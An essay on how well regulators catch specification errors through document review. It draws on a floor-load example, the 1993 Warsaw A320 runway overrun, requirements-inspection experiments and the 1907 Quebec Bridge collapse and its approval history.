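# Can Regulators Catch Specification Errors by Reviewing Documents? Evidence from Buildings, Aircraft, Reactors and AI Safety Cases

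## Specification errors, execution errors and what a reviewer reads

In safety regulation, document review means approving or assessing a design from the plans, calculations, certificates and written arguments that the applicant submits, without running tests or inspections. Regulators rely on it for tall buildings, aircraft and nuclear reactors, and outside reviewers have recently begun to read AI developers' safety arguments. A careful reviewer can find that a design violates its stated requirements, but it is much less clear whether the reviewer can find that the requirements themselves are wrong.

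An engineering project starts with a need, such as a floor that will hold whatever people put on it. The client or an engineer turns the need into a specification, a written statement of what the design must do or withstand and the assumptions it rests on. A designer then produces a design to meet the specification, and a builder or manufacturer makes the product. In the process industry, according to Jahanian (2025) in *What was Said, What was not Said*, the plant owner is best placed to state the needs and the supplier to add the detailed technical requirements, so the specification may have two authors.

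A specification error is a requirement or assumption that is wrong, missing or too weak. It arises when a need is translated into a specification, so a design can meet the specification in full and still be unsafe. An execution error arises later, when a wrong calculation, drawing, report or piece of work leaves the design or the product short of the stated requirement. Accident investigators use much the same division. Under the root-cause scheme in ABS Group's *Design Output Incorrect*, an investigator who traces a bad drawing to bad instructions must record the fault under design input. One of the scheme's examples is an execution error. A company asked for an extra flow indicator in a cooling-water line, and someone added it to the requirements document, but nobody told the design staff, and the system later failed in service.

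Verification checks that a design meets its specification. Validation checks that the specification fits the real need and the real conditions of use. *Notes on Properties Needed in Software Safety Requirements* (Ladkin and Sieker, 2014) reproduces a message in which the software engineer Martyn Thomas says that developers must provide evidence that the system has its specified properties, while the owner, operator or regulator must determine whether those properties suffice in the real world. On that view, a regulator that only verifies has repeated the developer's work and may not have done its own.

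The regulator often writes part of the specification. A prescriptive rule fixes a measurable feature, such as a minimum thickness, which a reviewer can check with a ruler on a drawing. But an error in the rule passes into every design that complies with it, and a reviewer whose own authority wrote the rule has little reason to doubt it. A functional requirement states the result to be achieved and leaves the means to the designer. This makes the purpose explicit, but the reviewer then has to exercise judgement. Jahanian's example is a requirement to reduce common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards together, as far as practically possible. An assessor can't measure compliance with that requirement and has to judge it by reading the design documents.

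Some regulators ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The author breaks the main claim into steps and attaches evidence to each. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine one of the steps. The format should help reviewers find specification errors, because the author has to write down assumptions about use that reviewers can challenge. Engineers dispute how well it works in practice.

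### A floor for an archive

The imposed load on a floor is the weight of people, furniture and stored goods, excluding the structure and the services beneath it. Engineers state this load in kilonewtons per square metre (kN/m²), and one kilonewton is roughly the weight of 100 kilograms. The right figure depends on what the room is for. *Steel Buildings in Europe*, Infosteel's guide for designers, gives design values from 2.0 to 7.5 kN/m², and a client may ask for more than the minimum. The draft revision of the European load standard, *prEN 1991-1-1* (from EVS, the Estonian standards body), puts archive and storage areas in a separate category from administration areas.

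Suppose the client's engineer specifies 2.5 kN/m² and applies a safety factor of 1.5. The floor must then carry

2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 kN/m².

The designer produces a floor that can carry 4.0 kN/m², which passes because it is about 7 per cent above the required 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75. The occupier then fills the room with archives weighing 7.5 kN/m², nearly twice what the floor can bear. If the specification had given the right load, the same factor would have required a floor that could carry 7.5 × 1.5 = 11.25 kN/m², but a designer who had only the figure of 2.5 had no reason to make it that strong.

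A second designer uses the same 2.5, for a room that really will be an office, but makes an arithmetic error. The calculation ends in 4.0, but the floor as drawn carries 3.0. This is an execution error, and the design fails its specification. With these numbers, this floor is still less dangerous than the first designer's. The error has cut the safety factor from 1.5 to 1.2, but the floor can still carry more than the expected load and might stand for decades.

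A reviewer who recalculates the office floor gets 3.0 and sends the design back. Recalculating the archive floor gives 4.0 every time, so repeating the calculation only makes the reviewer more confident in a floor that will fail. Somebody has to ask what the room is for to find the fault.

### The Warsaw landing of 1993

Real systems fail in the same way as the archive floor. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw, and two of the 70 people on board died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) is the official account. A storm front was crossing the airport. Pilots who had just landed reported windshear, an abrupt change of wind along the approach, so the crew added about 20 knots to their speed, as their airline's manual allowed. They came in fast, with a strong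 tailwind, banking slightly to the right against the crosswind. The right main wheels touched down 770 metres past the runway threshold, and the left main wheels touched down nine seconds later, 755 metres further on.

Three devices slow an A320 on the ground: spoilers, which are panels that rise from the wing and destroy its lift; thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards; and wheel brakes. Thomas (2016) explains in *How Can Software Be So Hard?* that spoilers or reversers deployed in the air would crash the aircraft, so the designers had to lock them until it was on the ground. They defined "on the ground" by a set of measurements. The spoilers would extend only if the shock absorbers on both main legs had compressed, each under at least 6,300 kilograms, or if the wheels on both legs were turning at more than 72 knots. The reversers needed both shock absorbers compressed, whatever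 the wheel speed. The crew could not override these locks. While the aircraft rolled on one leg, both devices stayed locked. The wheel brakes, which had their own wheel-speed condition, took effect only about four seconds after the left wheels touched down.

The aircraft needed to brake once it had landed, but its software was specified to brake once both landing-gear legs bore weight or both sets of wheels spun. On an ordinary landing, the delay between the two is too short to matter. O'Reilly's *Safety requirements*, an extract from Ian Sommerville's textbook *Software Engineering*, concludes that the braking software worked as specified but that the specification was incomplete because it did not allow for a rare situation.

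The facts support Sommerville's reading, but the Warsaw commission did not describe the accident that way. It found the aircraft serviceable and placed the cause first on the crew, who had continued with a tailwind well beyond the 10-knot limit when they could still have broken off the landing. It placed the braking logic second, as a design feature that limited what the crew could do. The commission's distances suggest that the lock still mattered a good deal. At its average deceleration, the aircraft needed about 310 more metres of runway, and it had covered more than twice that with the spoilers and reversers locked. The commission asked the manufacturer to study an emergency override. It did not examine how the certifying authorities had reviewed the logic, so the accident illustrates the error but provides no evidence about how well reviewers catch it.

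Specification errors were common in at least one well-known analysis, which covered 34 control system incidents and was carried out by the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Inadequate specification was the primary cause in 44 per cent of the incidents, and design and implementation in 15 per cent, according to a trade press summary, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. The analysis appears in HSE's *Out of control* (2003), which carries it over from the 1995 edition.

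Such percentages deserve some suspicion. In *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software*, Johnson and Holloway compared two surveys of software bug reports, one of which blamed requirements for 24 per cent of bugs and the other for 8 per cent. They attributed the gap to classification, because one analyst had sorted bugs into nine categories and the other into several dozen. They also warned of hindsight: after an accident, anyone can write a requirement that would have prevented it, so almost any failure can be called a missing requirement. Their example is a Boeing 717 whose right engine shut down after take-off in 2002, when both channels of its electronic controller failed. One channel probably failed because bits had flipped in unused memory that engineers had filled with ones. An analyst could call that fill pattern a design detail, or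 a breach of an earlier requirement to tolerate flipped bits. The other channel had cracked solder joints, which a better software requirement would not have prevented. The label "specification error" is safest when a document from before the accident records the requirement or assumption and the design demonstrably met it.

### What a reader of papers can use

Contradictions are the only kind of evidence that a reviewer can find from the documents alone. The English text of the Warsaw report contains one. On an early page, the aircraft descends through 50 feet at 158.8 knots, about 20 knots above the recommended speed for its weight. Twenty pages later, the report gives the same speed but describes it as about 30 knots above the recommended speed. The investigators also quote the manual's figure of 130 knots, which shows that 30 is correct.

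Long documents make this harder. Ladkin and Sieker retell a case from the computer scientist David Harel, who found that the requirements for a chemical plant covered one small warning message in three widely separated places, and that the three passages were inconsistent. They argue that consistency is a matter of logic and that people often cannot check it reliably by hand. When one group of engineers translated the requirements for an aircraft's flight guidance system into formal logic, they changed virtually all of them. Ladkin rewrote the A320 crew manual's description of the braking system in a formal notation, which helped to identify ambiguities and gaps.

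A reviewer can spot a departure from a code by comparing the design with the code. If a drawing labels a room "records store" and the calculation uses a floor load of 2.5 kN/m², the reviewer can look up that category and object that the load is too low. The code doesn't help if the room is labelled only "Room 14", because 2.5 kN/m² is acceptable for some rooms.

Comparison with similar designs may still work there. A reviewer who has passed a dozen archives at 7.5 will question one at 2.5, provided the papers show that it is an archive. But similarity can mislead. Johnson and Holloway quote Peter Ladkin's analysis of the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, in which he observed that the programmers had worked to the requirements of its predecessor, Ariane 4. Nobody carried a limit on the range of values over into Ariane 5's specification, and the rocket's behaviour went outside that limit.

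The reviewer's remaining resource is independent knowledge of how the system will be used. Michael Jackson, a writer on software development whom Ladkin and Sieker quote at length, imagined a zoo turnstile with an entry price of two coins. A programmer at a desk expects the sequence coin, coin, pass to repeat, and may build a machine that enforces it. That machine would not allow a teacher to feed in forty coins as fast as she can while her twenty children go through. The written requirements (nobody enters without paying, and everyone who has paid may enter) don't mention this case, so the reviewer has to know about school trips to 
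see the problem.

Omissions are harder to see than mistakes because a mistake is written in the document, where a reader who reaches it can check it. A missing requirement also affects later work. As Jahanian points out, the designers do not design for it, and the people who verify and validate do not examine it, since in practice both checks mostly measure compliance with the same document. Validation then does little more than repeat verification. Authors also tend to write down what a system must do and leave out what it must never do. They will specify that a valve closes when tank pressure passes 98 bar, but seldom that nothing may reset a pump's trip relay during an emergency shutdown.

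A written requirement can look sound even when it specifies the wrong thing. O'Reilly's *Control*, a chapter of the casebook *What Went Wrong?*, describes a firefighting water supply with a low-pressure alarm. Someone shut off the supply by mistake, but pressure trapped in the line kept the alarm silent. The alarm could detect low pressure, as its designers had specified, but they had wanted to know whether there was water.

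Checklists help reviewers find some omissions. Lecture slides from the University of Glasgow give two signs that a specification is incomplete: it never refers to one of the sensors, or it never uses one of the legal values. Full completeness would take perfect foresight, so Ladkin and Sieker accept only completeness relative to a chosen list of criteria. A reader who listed the possible states of the A320's two main landing gear legs would soon have reached "one compressed, one not", but would still have had to know how long a fast landing in a crosswind can keep the aircraft in that state. Experiments have measured how often readers find faults of both sorts.

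### Four outcomes of a review

When a reviewer has only the documents for a design with a specification error, the review can end in one of four ways.

1. The fault was not visible in the papers. The drawings of the archive floor give a room number and no use.
2. The fault was visible but unnoticed. "Records store" appears on one drawing and 2.5 kN/m² in a calculation forty pages away, and the reviewer does not connect them.
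3. The reviewer noticed the fault but the design passed. The reviewer queries the load, the applicant replies that the client has confirmed it, and the approval goes out.
4. The reviewer noticed the fault and the applicant corrected it.

Whether a fault is invisible or merely unnoticed depends partly on who is reading. A reviewer who knows that the tenant keeps a century of paper files will find the figure 2.5 suspicious on any drawing. A fault should count as visible if a competent reader with the knowledge the job requires could have inferred it from what the applicant sent.

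A false pass is a faulty design that the review approved, and the remedy depends on why that happened. If the documents contained no evidence of the fault, more reading time would not help, and the regulator has to demand other documents or inspect directly. If the evidence was there but reviewers missed it, the likely problem is too little review capacity, meaning the reviewers, skills, time and access available for each submission. If a reviewer saw the fault and still passed the design, capacity was sufficient, but the reviewer lacked the power or the will to refuse.

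## Experiments on finding faults in requirements documents

In a real approval, nobody knows how many faults the documents contain, so nobody can say what share the reviewer found. Software researchers avoided this problem by giving people a requirements document whose faults the researchers had already listed, then counting how many the readers reported. A requirements document is the specification for a program and is normally written before the code. The readers had little besides the document to work from, much as a regulator's reviewer has only the applicant's file.

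### Nine teams read a railway specification

Martin and Tsai (1990), in *N-Fold Inspection*, tested having several teams inspect the same document separately and then pool their findings. Any one team might miss many faults, but another team might find some of them. Schneider, Martin and Tsai (1992), in *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents*, followed this pilot with a more controlled experiment. They prepared a standard document, inserted a known number of faults of specific types, and gave it to nine independent teams. The experiment confirmed the pilot's finding that a single inspection detects few of the faults. The teams' performance also varied, and some types of fault were harder to find than others.

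*The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, by Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi of the Technion in Haifa, reports that in the nine-team experiment one team found on average 35.1 per cent of the faults, and all nine together found 77.8 per cent. The three researchers ran experiments of the same kind after that experiment.

Kantorowitz and colleagues also report that the document was 22 pages long, specified a real-time system for controlling railway traffic from one centre, and contained 99 planted faults in six categories. The readers were fourth-year computer engineering students at the University of Minnesota, who worked in teams of three with six hours per team. The Technion paper attaches these details to the 1990 pilot and calls the 1992 experiment a repeat of it, but 77 faults out of 99 is 77.8 per cent, so the count of 99 very probably applies to the 1992 experiment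 too. If so, 27 people spent up to 162 hours in total on 22 pages, and no one found the remaining 22 faults.

### Why nine teams did not find nearly everything

Suppose that every fault is equally easy to find and that a team has a chance p of finding any one of them. The team misses a given fault with a chance of 1 − p. If N teams work independently, they all miss it with a chance of (1 − p)^N, so the share of faults that at least one team finds should be

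1 − (1 − p)^N.

With the 1992 figures, p is 0.351 and N is 9:

1 − 0.649^9 ≈ 1 − 0.02 = 0.98.

Nine teams should therefore have found 98 per cent of the faults and left two out of 99. They left about 22.

This gap could arise even if the teams did not copy from each other. The formula is wrong because it assumes that every fault has the same average chance of being found. In an extreme case, if each team had a 70 per cent chance of finding each fault in one half and no chance of finding those in the other, one team would find 35 per cent of the faults on average, as in the experiment, but nine teams would find 50 per cent, and so would nine hundred. Any variation in difficulty lowers the pooled rate below the formula's prediction, because extra teams mostly find the easy faults again.

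A less extreme mix reproduces both of the 1992 figures. If each team has a 45 per cent chance of finding each of 78 per cent of the faults and no chance of finding the rest, one team finds 35 per cent and nine teams together find 78 per cent. Other mixes would also fit. Nine teams that each have a 10 per cent chance of finding a fault will still all miss it 39 per cent of the time, so some of the missed 22 per cent may have been very hard to find but not impossible. The pooled figure also doesn't distinguish faults that are hard for anybody to find from faults that are hard for final-year students who have all taken the same courses. An experimenter would need readers with different training to tell them apart.

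Kantorowitz and colleagues found the same shortfall with other documents, including a two-page specification for software to run a costume shop, with 18 planted faults, and a three-page specification for an automatic missile launcher. The launcher document contained 17 faults according to the text, but the appendix lists 21. The predictions in the last column come from putting each single-team rate into the formula.

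| Document and readers | Teams pooled | One team found | All teams found | Formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway control, final-year students | 9 | 35.1% | 77.8% | 98% |
| Costume shop, final-year students | 7 | 38.9% | 83.3% | 97% |
| Missile launcher, final-year students | 8 | 36% | 76.4% | 97% |
| Costume shop, students after one year | 8 | 22.9% | 62.1% | 88% |
| Missile launcher, students after one year | 7 | 20.1% | 58.8% | 79% |

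In every row, pooling at least doubles the yield. But on the costume-shop document, eight teams of beginners (24 people) still found much less than seven teams of older students. To describe this, the Technion researchers proposed a model with a ceiling, the share of faults that an unlimited number of teams of a given kind would find. They put it at about 0.8 for final-year students and 0.6 for beginners. They assumed that, among the faults below the ceiling, a team's chance of finding each one falls in a straight line from 0.9 for the easiest to zero for the hardest. A single team of final-year students should then find 0.8 × 0.9 / 2 = 36 per cent of the faults, which is about right. For nine teams the model gives roughly 71 per cent, which is too low for the railway document but much closer than 98.

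The ceiling matters to anyone who uses agreement between reviewers as a sign that few faults remain. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) lists capture-recapture, a statistical method, among the ways of estimating how many faults a document contains. In its simplest form, the estimate is the number of faults one reader found times the number a second reader found, divided by the number they both found. In the mix of faults just described, two teams would each find about 35 of the 99 faults, with about 16 in common, so the estimate would be 35 × 35 / 16, or about 77. That estimate covers only the faults such teams are able to see and leaves out the other 22.

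### Contradictions and omissions

The 1992 document had six categories of fault, and the detection rate in each category would be more useful than the total for studying specification errors. The costume-shop experiment gives some idea of how detection rates differ between faults, because Kantorowitz and colleagues printed the document, the list of faults and, for one run, the number of teams that found each fault.

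Seven of the 18 faults were contradictions. For example, the software must list customers active over the last three years but delete customer records after two years. Four were missing functions, such as a way to update the stock. The other seven were missing information, such as what an order or an invoice should contain.

No fault was found by all seven teams in that run, and most were found by fewer than half of them. If the chart of results follows the numbering of the printed list, as it appears to, the two faults found most often were both contradictions, and six teams caught each. One was the clash between two years and three. The other was between a rule that staff can cancel orders and a rule that they can't cancel guaranteed ones. Five teams caught each of the next three faults, two more contradictions and one omission. The three faults that nobody caught were all omissions. The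 document didn't provide for online help, define an invoice, or separate seasonal stock from the rest.

The numbers are small, and it is debatable whether the omissions were faults. A student could reasonably think that the layout of an invoice is for the designer to decide, and so doesn't have to be in the specification. Still, the results fit the expectation that omissions are harder to find than contradictions, because the reader has to notice something that isn't on the page.

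Instructions also affected what the students found. They normally heard a lecture on the kinds of fault to look for. In one run the instructor did not explain that they should look for missing information and missing functions, and they found only a few faults of those kinds. The researchers discarded the run and gave no figures for it. Those figures would have been useful, because a regulator's reviewer may well be told to confirm that a design complies with the listed requirements but not to look for requirements missing from the list.

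Most of the faults listed for the missile-launcher document concern its own logic. For example, it gives a tolerance on distance in degrees, and one rule depends on whether an aircraft is below two kilometres, although the radar reports height only as low, medium or high. The document also makes an assumption that is not on the list and is more dangerous than either of these faults. The radar classes an aircraft as friendly if it receives a special signal from it, and as an enemy otherwise. The document requires that the launcher never fire at a friendly aircraft. But a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter would count as an enemy, and the launcher, which fires without human involvement, could shoot at it even if the software followed its rules exactly.

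This is the same sort of error as the Airbus definition of "on the ground". The researchers analysed only the faults on their list, so a team that spotted this one would have got no credit for it. Their mistake is understandable, since they wrote the document partly as a joke (the customer is called Colombian Mafia Ltd.) and needed only faults that they could count. But an experiment of this kind can measure only how well teams find errors that the researchers already know about, and researchers are unlikely to notice an error in an assumption that seems natural to them.

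### Checklists and assigned roles

Adding more readers of the same kind brings diminishing returns, so the next step is to have them read differently. *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections: A Replicated Experiment* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) compared three ways of reading, with 48 graduate students in sixteen teams of three. *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections: A Replication Using Professional Subjects* (Porter and Votta) repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications manufacturer.

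Readers in the "ad hoc" condition received only a classification of faults. Readers in the checklist condition received questions adapted from industrial checklists. In the "scenario" condition, each of the three team members followed a procedure for finding a different kind of fault. One looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

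Each team read a 24-page specification for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generating plant, which had 42 known faults, and a 31-page specification for a car's cruise control, which had 26. The researchers had found these faults by inspecting the documents themselves. All of them were either in the original documents or introduced by accident when the researchers adapted the text. Readers had two hours alone with each document, and then the team had up to two hours to meet and agree on a joint list of faults. The table gives the average share of the known faults that appeared on those lists.

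| Document and method | Student teams | Professional teams |
|---|---|---|
| Water level, ad hoc | 43% | 24% |
| Water level, checklist | 41% | 17% |
| Water level, scenarios | 57% | 43% |
| Cruise control, ad hoc | 31% | 27% |
| Cruise control, checklist | 24% | 15% |
| Cruise control, scenarios | 45% | 33% |

Over both documents, scenarios raised the professionals' fault detection rate from 21 to 38 per cent and the students' from 35 to 51 per cent. Checklists did no better than reading without a prescribed method, and among the professionals they did worse. Porter and Votta regard checklist questions as too general to help much. A question such as whether all interfaces are clearly defined identifies a possible problem but gives no method for finding it, whereas a scenario gives the reader steps to carry out.

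Scenario readers seem to have been no less effective at detecting faults outside their assigned classes, according to the University of Maryland's summary of this research. This is reassuring because the three scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist covered.

The advantage of scenarios is plausible but not settled. Each professional figure in the table is an average of only two team inspections. Teams that began with scenarios had to use them again in the second round, since they could hardly forget what they had learned, and Porter and Votta admit that they can't rule out that these teams were more able. *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) reports an independent replication that used the original researchers' materials and got partly different results. The replicators also had trouble applying the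 materials in a setting with a different culture and different skills. Checklists did no better than unaided reading, which is a concern for any authority that relies on checklists.

Basili, Green and colleagues assigned roles differently, in a method they called perspective-based reading. One team member reads as the system's tester, another as its developer and another as its user. The user's role comes closest to validation, because that reader has to imagine using the finished system. According to the University of Maryland's summary, professionals at NASA tried the method in two runs, and it was effective on generic documents for both individuals and teams. A reader in the user's role still has to know how users behave, as with Jackson's turnstile.

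### Faults that a reader found and the team lost

The meetings in the Lucent experiment were of little use. On average, the professionals found 5.0 per cent of the known faults for the first time in their meetings, but left off the joint list another 6.7 per cent that at least one member had listed privately. The students gained 3.9 per cent and lost 7.2 per cent. The net effect was slightly negative in both groups and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

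Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may have convinced a reader that a fault wasn't real, or that the reader could no longer reconstruct it. They think the loss could be larger in practice, where one or two weeks usually pass between reading and meeting, compared with a day or two in the experiment.

So even among colleagues with no stake in the document, faults that someone noticed did not always get recorded. A regulator's reviewer has a harder task, because they discuss the document with an applicant who wants approval. An easy and sensible precaution is to put each reviewer's own list on file before the discussion, so that a later reader can at least see which doubts disappeared and ask why.

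### False alarms and the cost of more readers

A detection rate on its own can mislead, because a reader who objected to every line of a document would find every visible fault without giving a useful review. The forms in Porter and Votta's experiment had a category for false positives (reported faults that were not real), but the published comparison is of correctly detected faults. The Technion researchers did not analyse reports of faults that were not on their list.

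Studies of code inspection give a rough idea of how much of what reviewers report is noise. In an experiment by Knight and Myers, described in the review by Porter and colleagues, 14 graduate students inspected a program of more than 4,000 lines with 45 planted defects. They found 30 of the defects, a high rate compared with the requirements experiments. They also raised 115 issues, of which only about 26 appeared to affect how the program ran. In an industrial study of more than 100 inspections, about 60 per cent of the issues reviewers recorded had no effect on the system's behaviour.

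Many of those issues were worth fixing for whoever maintained the program later, so they were not all false alarms. But answering each one takes somebody's time. Having nine teams read the document adds to this work because it pools their mistaken objections as well as their discoveries, and in the method that Schneider and colleagues developed, a single moderator has to sort out the duplicates.

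Inspection takes a lot of time, even with one team. A typical release of software for one of AT&T's telephone switches needed roughly 1,500 inspections, most with four or more participants. Porter and colleagues estimate that inspections lengthened the schedule for one release from 60 weeks to 70. They also cite a calculation that each hour spent inspecting requirements at Shell Research saved 30 hours of maintenance. They point out that such calculations assume nobody would otherwise have caught the faults before release, though testing would surely have caught some.

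A regulator can't always count on later testing to catch errors that reviewers miss. Software developers can run a program to see how it behaves, but nobody loads an office building until it fails before it is occupied. This makes early document review more valuable for buildings, but it doesn't make reviewers better at finding errors.

### From student readers to a regulator

Most of the people in these experiments were students, but Porter and Votta's experiment gives no reason to expect professionals to do better. Their professionals found fewer faults than the students with every method and on both documents. Kantorowitz and colleagues nevertheless cited the experiment as evidence that professionals find more faults, and suggested a ceiling of 0.9 for professional teams.

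That doesn't mean that experience is harmful, because familiarity with the documents' notation may have counted for more than years in the job. Most of each document was in a formal notation of tables. The students were taking a graduate course in formal methods, while the professionals had two lectures of 75 minutes each. Scenarios ranked above the other two methods for both students and professionals, but the rates differed between the groups. It would be a mistake to take 35 per cent, or any other figure in the tables, as the rate at which a building inspector or an aircraft certifier finds errors.

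A specialist reviewer has some advantages over the people in these experiments. Porter and Votta note that reviewers in industry may know more about the field than their students did, and the archive floor shows how much that knowledge can matter. A regulator can also send questions to the applicant, which the participants could not do.

Other differences probably made faults easier to find in the experiments than in regulatory review. Participants knew their task was to find faults, while a reviewer who has approved the last forty submissions may expect to approve the next one. The documents were also short. Porter and Votta describe theirs as considerably smaller than industrial specifications, and contradictions are harder to spot when the conflicting statements are hundreds of pages apart.

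Only one experiment tested whether more time helps reviewers. Kantorowitz and colleagues gave one class 20 minutes with the costume-shop specification and another class 40, and the results were roughly the same, presumably because the students had already found what they could see. But the specification was only two pages long, so the students were not short of time as an overloaded reviewer is. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much extra hours would help with a full-size submission.

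Better training looks more promising, though the evidence comes from code. Porter and colleagues describe work by Rifkin and Deimel, who noticed that inspections had reduced the number of defects found in testing but not, by much, the number customers reported. Reviewers had learned how to run an inspection meeting but had received little guidance on how to analyse what they were reading. Rifkin and Deimel followed three development groups of 30 to 35 people each and gave one of them a day and a half of training in how to read and understand programs. Customer reports of defects fell by 90 per cent for that group and did not change for the other two. Only one group was trained, so something else may have caused part of the fall. The earlier gap between testing and customer reports is still relevant to specification errors, because it is often customers who first discover whether a system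 does what people need.

The experiments are also relevant to interpreting accident statistics. The Health and Safety Executive's figure of 44 per cent for inadequate specification came from 34 incidents, so it describes errors that had survived any earlier checks and is a poor guide to how often engineers make specification errors.

Suppose, for illustration, that a set of projects contains 80 execution errors and 20 specification errors. If checking catches three quarters of the execution errors and one quarter of the specification errors, 20 execution errors and 15 specification errors will remain. Specification errors were 20 per cent of the original errors but are 43 per cent (15 of 35) of those that can still cause an accident. A regulator that then repeated the applicant's calculations more thoroughly would raise that share further.

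## The Quebec Bridge: a government engineer objects to the specification

The readers in the experiments only had to list the faults they found, but in a real approval somebody also has to act on them. On 29 August 1907, the southern half of an unfinished railway bridge near Quebec collapsed into the St Lawrence river, killing 75 workers, according to the journal article *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907*. Four years earlier, a government engineer had read the bridge's specification and criticised the stresses it allowed. The main source for both events is the Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908), for which three engineers questioned the people involved and read their letters.

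### Who had to approve the bridge

The Quebec Bridge Company owned the project but had little money. The Canadian government promised it a million-dollar subsidy in 1900 and guaranteed its bonds in 1903. The subsidy agreement required government approval of the specification and the plans, and the Department of Railways and Canals was responsible for checking them. Collingwood Schreiber was the department's chief engineer, and Robert Douglas was its bridge engineer.

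The Phoenix Bridge Company of Pennsylvania designed and built the steelwork, with Peter Szlapka as its designing engineer. The owner's chief engineer, E. A. Hoare, came from railway work, and the Royal Commission found no evidence in his record that he could direct every branch of such a project. The owner therefore relied on its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper of New York. Few engineers in North America could match his experience and reputation.

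Hoare had written the first specification in 1898, mostly by copying the department's general specification for steel and iron bridges. Douglas read it and raised objections, but dropped them when Hoare explained that the document would serve only to invite preliminary tenders. Two years later the government made the specification part of the subsidy agreement. Only the main span changed, from 1,600 to 1,800 feet, and the commission found no evidence that the department's engineers had reconsidered the rest.

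### The stresses that Cooper allowed

Stress is the force on each square inch of steel. A specification sets a maximum stress, and the designer makes each member thick enough to stay below it. Cooper had proposed the longer span so that the piers could stand in shallower water, where they would be quicker to build and safer from ice. He estimated that the longer span would cost an extra $200,000 if the company modified the specification. His amendments, dated 2 June 1903, reduced the assumed wind load, increased the assumed weight of trains, and raised the permitted stresses to about 21,000 pounds per square inch under ordinary loads and 24,000 under extreme ones.

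He had a good engineering reason for wanting high stress limits. Most of the load on a very long bridge is its own weight, and at Quebec that weight produced about two-thirds of the stress in the main members. Higher limits allow thinner members, which weigh less and so leave less for the other members to carry. The commissioners accepted that a bridge of this size justified the highest stresses that were safe, but doubted that his limits were safe.

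The Royal Commission's technical appendices, including *A Comparison of the Design for Certain Chords of the Quebec Bridge* (1908), give the reasons. The engineers of Scotland's Forth Bridge, the only existing bridge with a comparable span, had allowed no more than 17,000 pounds per square inch in compression and had used steel about 25 per cent stronger than Quebec's. The commission believed Quebec's limit for ordinary loads had no precedent. In another appendix it was milder, describing the increase as in harmony with the most advanced practice and citing New York's great bridges. New York's Blackwell's Island Bridge had similar limits for extreme loads, but engineers were designing and building it at the same time as Quebec's, so it could not yet show that such limits were safe.

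The margin was thinnest for members in compression. Cooper's general formula for the permitted stress in a column was

24,000 − 100 × (l / r),

where l is the column's length and r measures how widely its steel is spread about its centre. A slender column has a high l/r and therefore a lower limit. At an l/r of 40 the limit is 20,000. For the lower chords, the heavy members along the bottom edge of the bridge, Cooper left out the second term. The commission did not think that this omission directly caused the failure. But it thought it unsafe to expect chords like Quebec's to withstand more than 32,000 pounds per square inch, and it held that no compression member in a great public structure should bear more than half its ultimate strength. On those figures the limit should have been 16,000.

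### Douglas's report and the review that never happened

Douglas reported on the amendments on 9 July 1903. According to the Royal Commission, he supported many of them but criticised the high stresses and Cooper's suggestion that the bridge could take heavier trains than the specification assumed. He advised the department to demand a complete new specification instead of amendments to the old one. The commissioners later found the amended document full of inconsistencies and ambiguities, which supported his advice.

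Schreiber sided with Cooper over his own engineer, Douglas, who had no further authority over the bridge. In a letter written on the day of Douglas's report, Schreiber called the amendments slight, argued for accepting them because of Cooper's reputation and careful study, and stressed that the work must not be delayed. But he did not want to leave Cooper unchecked, so he asked for permission to hire a competent bridge engineer to examine, and if necessary correct, the detailed drawings of every part. The cabinet agreed on 21 July in an order in council, a formal government decision.

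Cooper protested to Hoare: "This puts me in the position of a subordinate, which I cannot accept." Phoenix's chief engineer, John Sterling Deans, pressed Hoare to stop the plan. Deans had understood that Cooper's approval would be final and the government's a formality. He told Cooper that even Douglas would have been better than an unknown engineer. Cooper went to Ottawa to see Schreiber, and on 15 August the cabinet issued a new order that left out the independent engineer.

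The August order accepted Cooper's "new loadings" on condition that the bridge remained as efficient as the original specification required. Its text did not mention higher stresses, although the amendments were attached. The order also required Schreiber to approve each plan before anyone used it. Cooper nevertheless took the order as giving him a free hand. Schreiber testified that any later change should have come to him and to the department's bridge engineer, but the commission found no evidence that Schreiber ever questioned any of Cooper's decisions.

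The department's approval had little practical effect, because work went ahead without it. The factory began work on the first lower chords in July 1904, as soon as Cooper had approved the plans. In October, Deans wrote to Hoare that the government had not yet approved any of the main chord sections. By the end of the year, eight panels of lower chords were ready to ship. Hoare warned Deans in May 1907 that Cooper's signature did not satisfy the government's rules, but by then most of the southern half was standing.

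### A bridge heavier than its calculations

A designer has to guess a bridge's weight before designing its members, because they must carry that weight. Once there are drawings, the designer can calculate the weight from them, correct the guess and repeat until the guess matches the calculated weight. The Quebec specification required the dead load, the structure's own weight as assumed in the calculations, to be no less than the actual weight. Szlapka did not go back and correct his guess.

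| Source of the figure | Weight of steel in pounds |
|---|---|
| Phoenix's 1899 tender, for the 1,600-foot span | about 51 million |
| Szlapka's forecast to Hoare, April 1904 | 62,720,000 |
| Calculation from the completed drawings | 73,312,504 |
| Actual weight | 74,079,882 |

The bridge was therefore 18 per cent heavier than Szlapka's forecast. ENR's *Construction History* says the reason was that nobody recalculated the stresses after Cooper lengthened the span. According to the Royal Commission, Phoenix did make new calculations for the longer span, but based them on an assumed weight that was too low. By early 1905, Phoenix had made only a small part of the steelwork. The drawings of the anchor arm, the part between the main pier and the shore, were already complete enough to calculate its weight to within about 2 per cent, but nobody did so.

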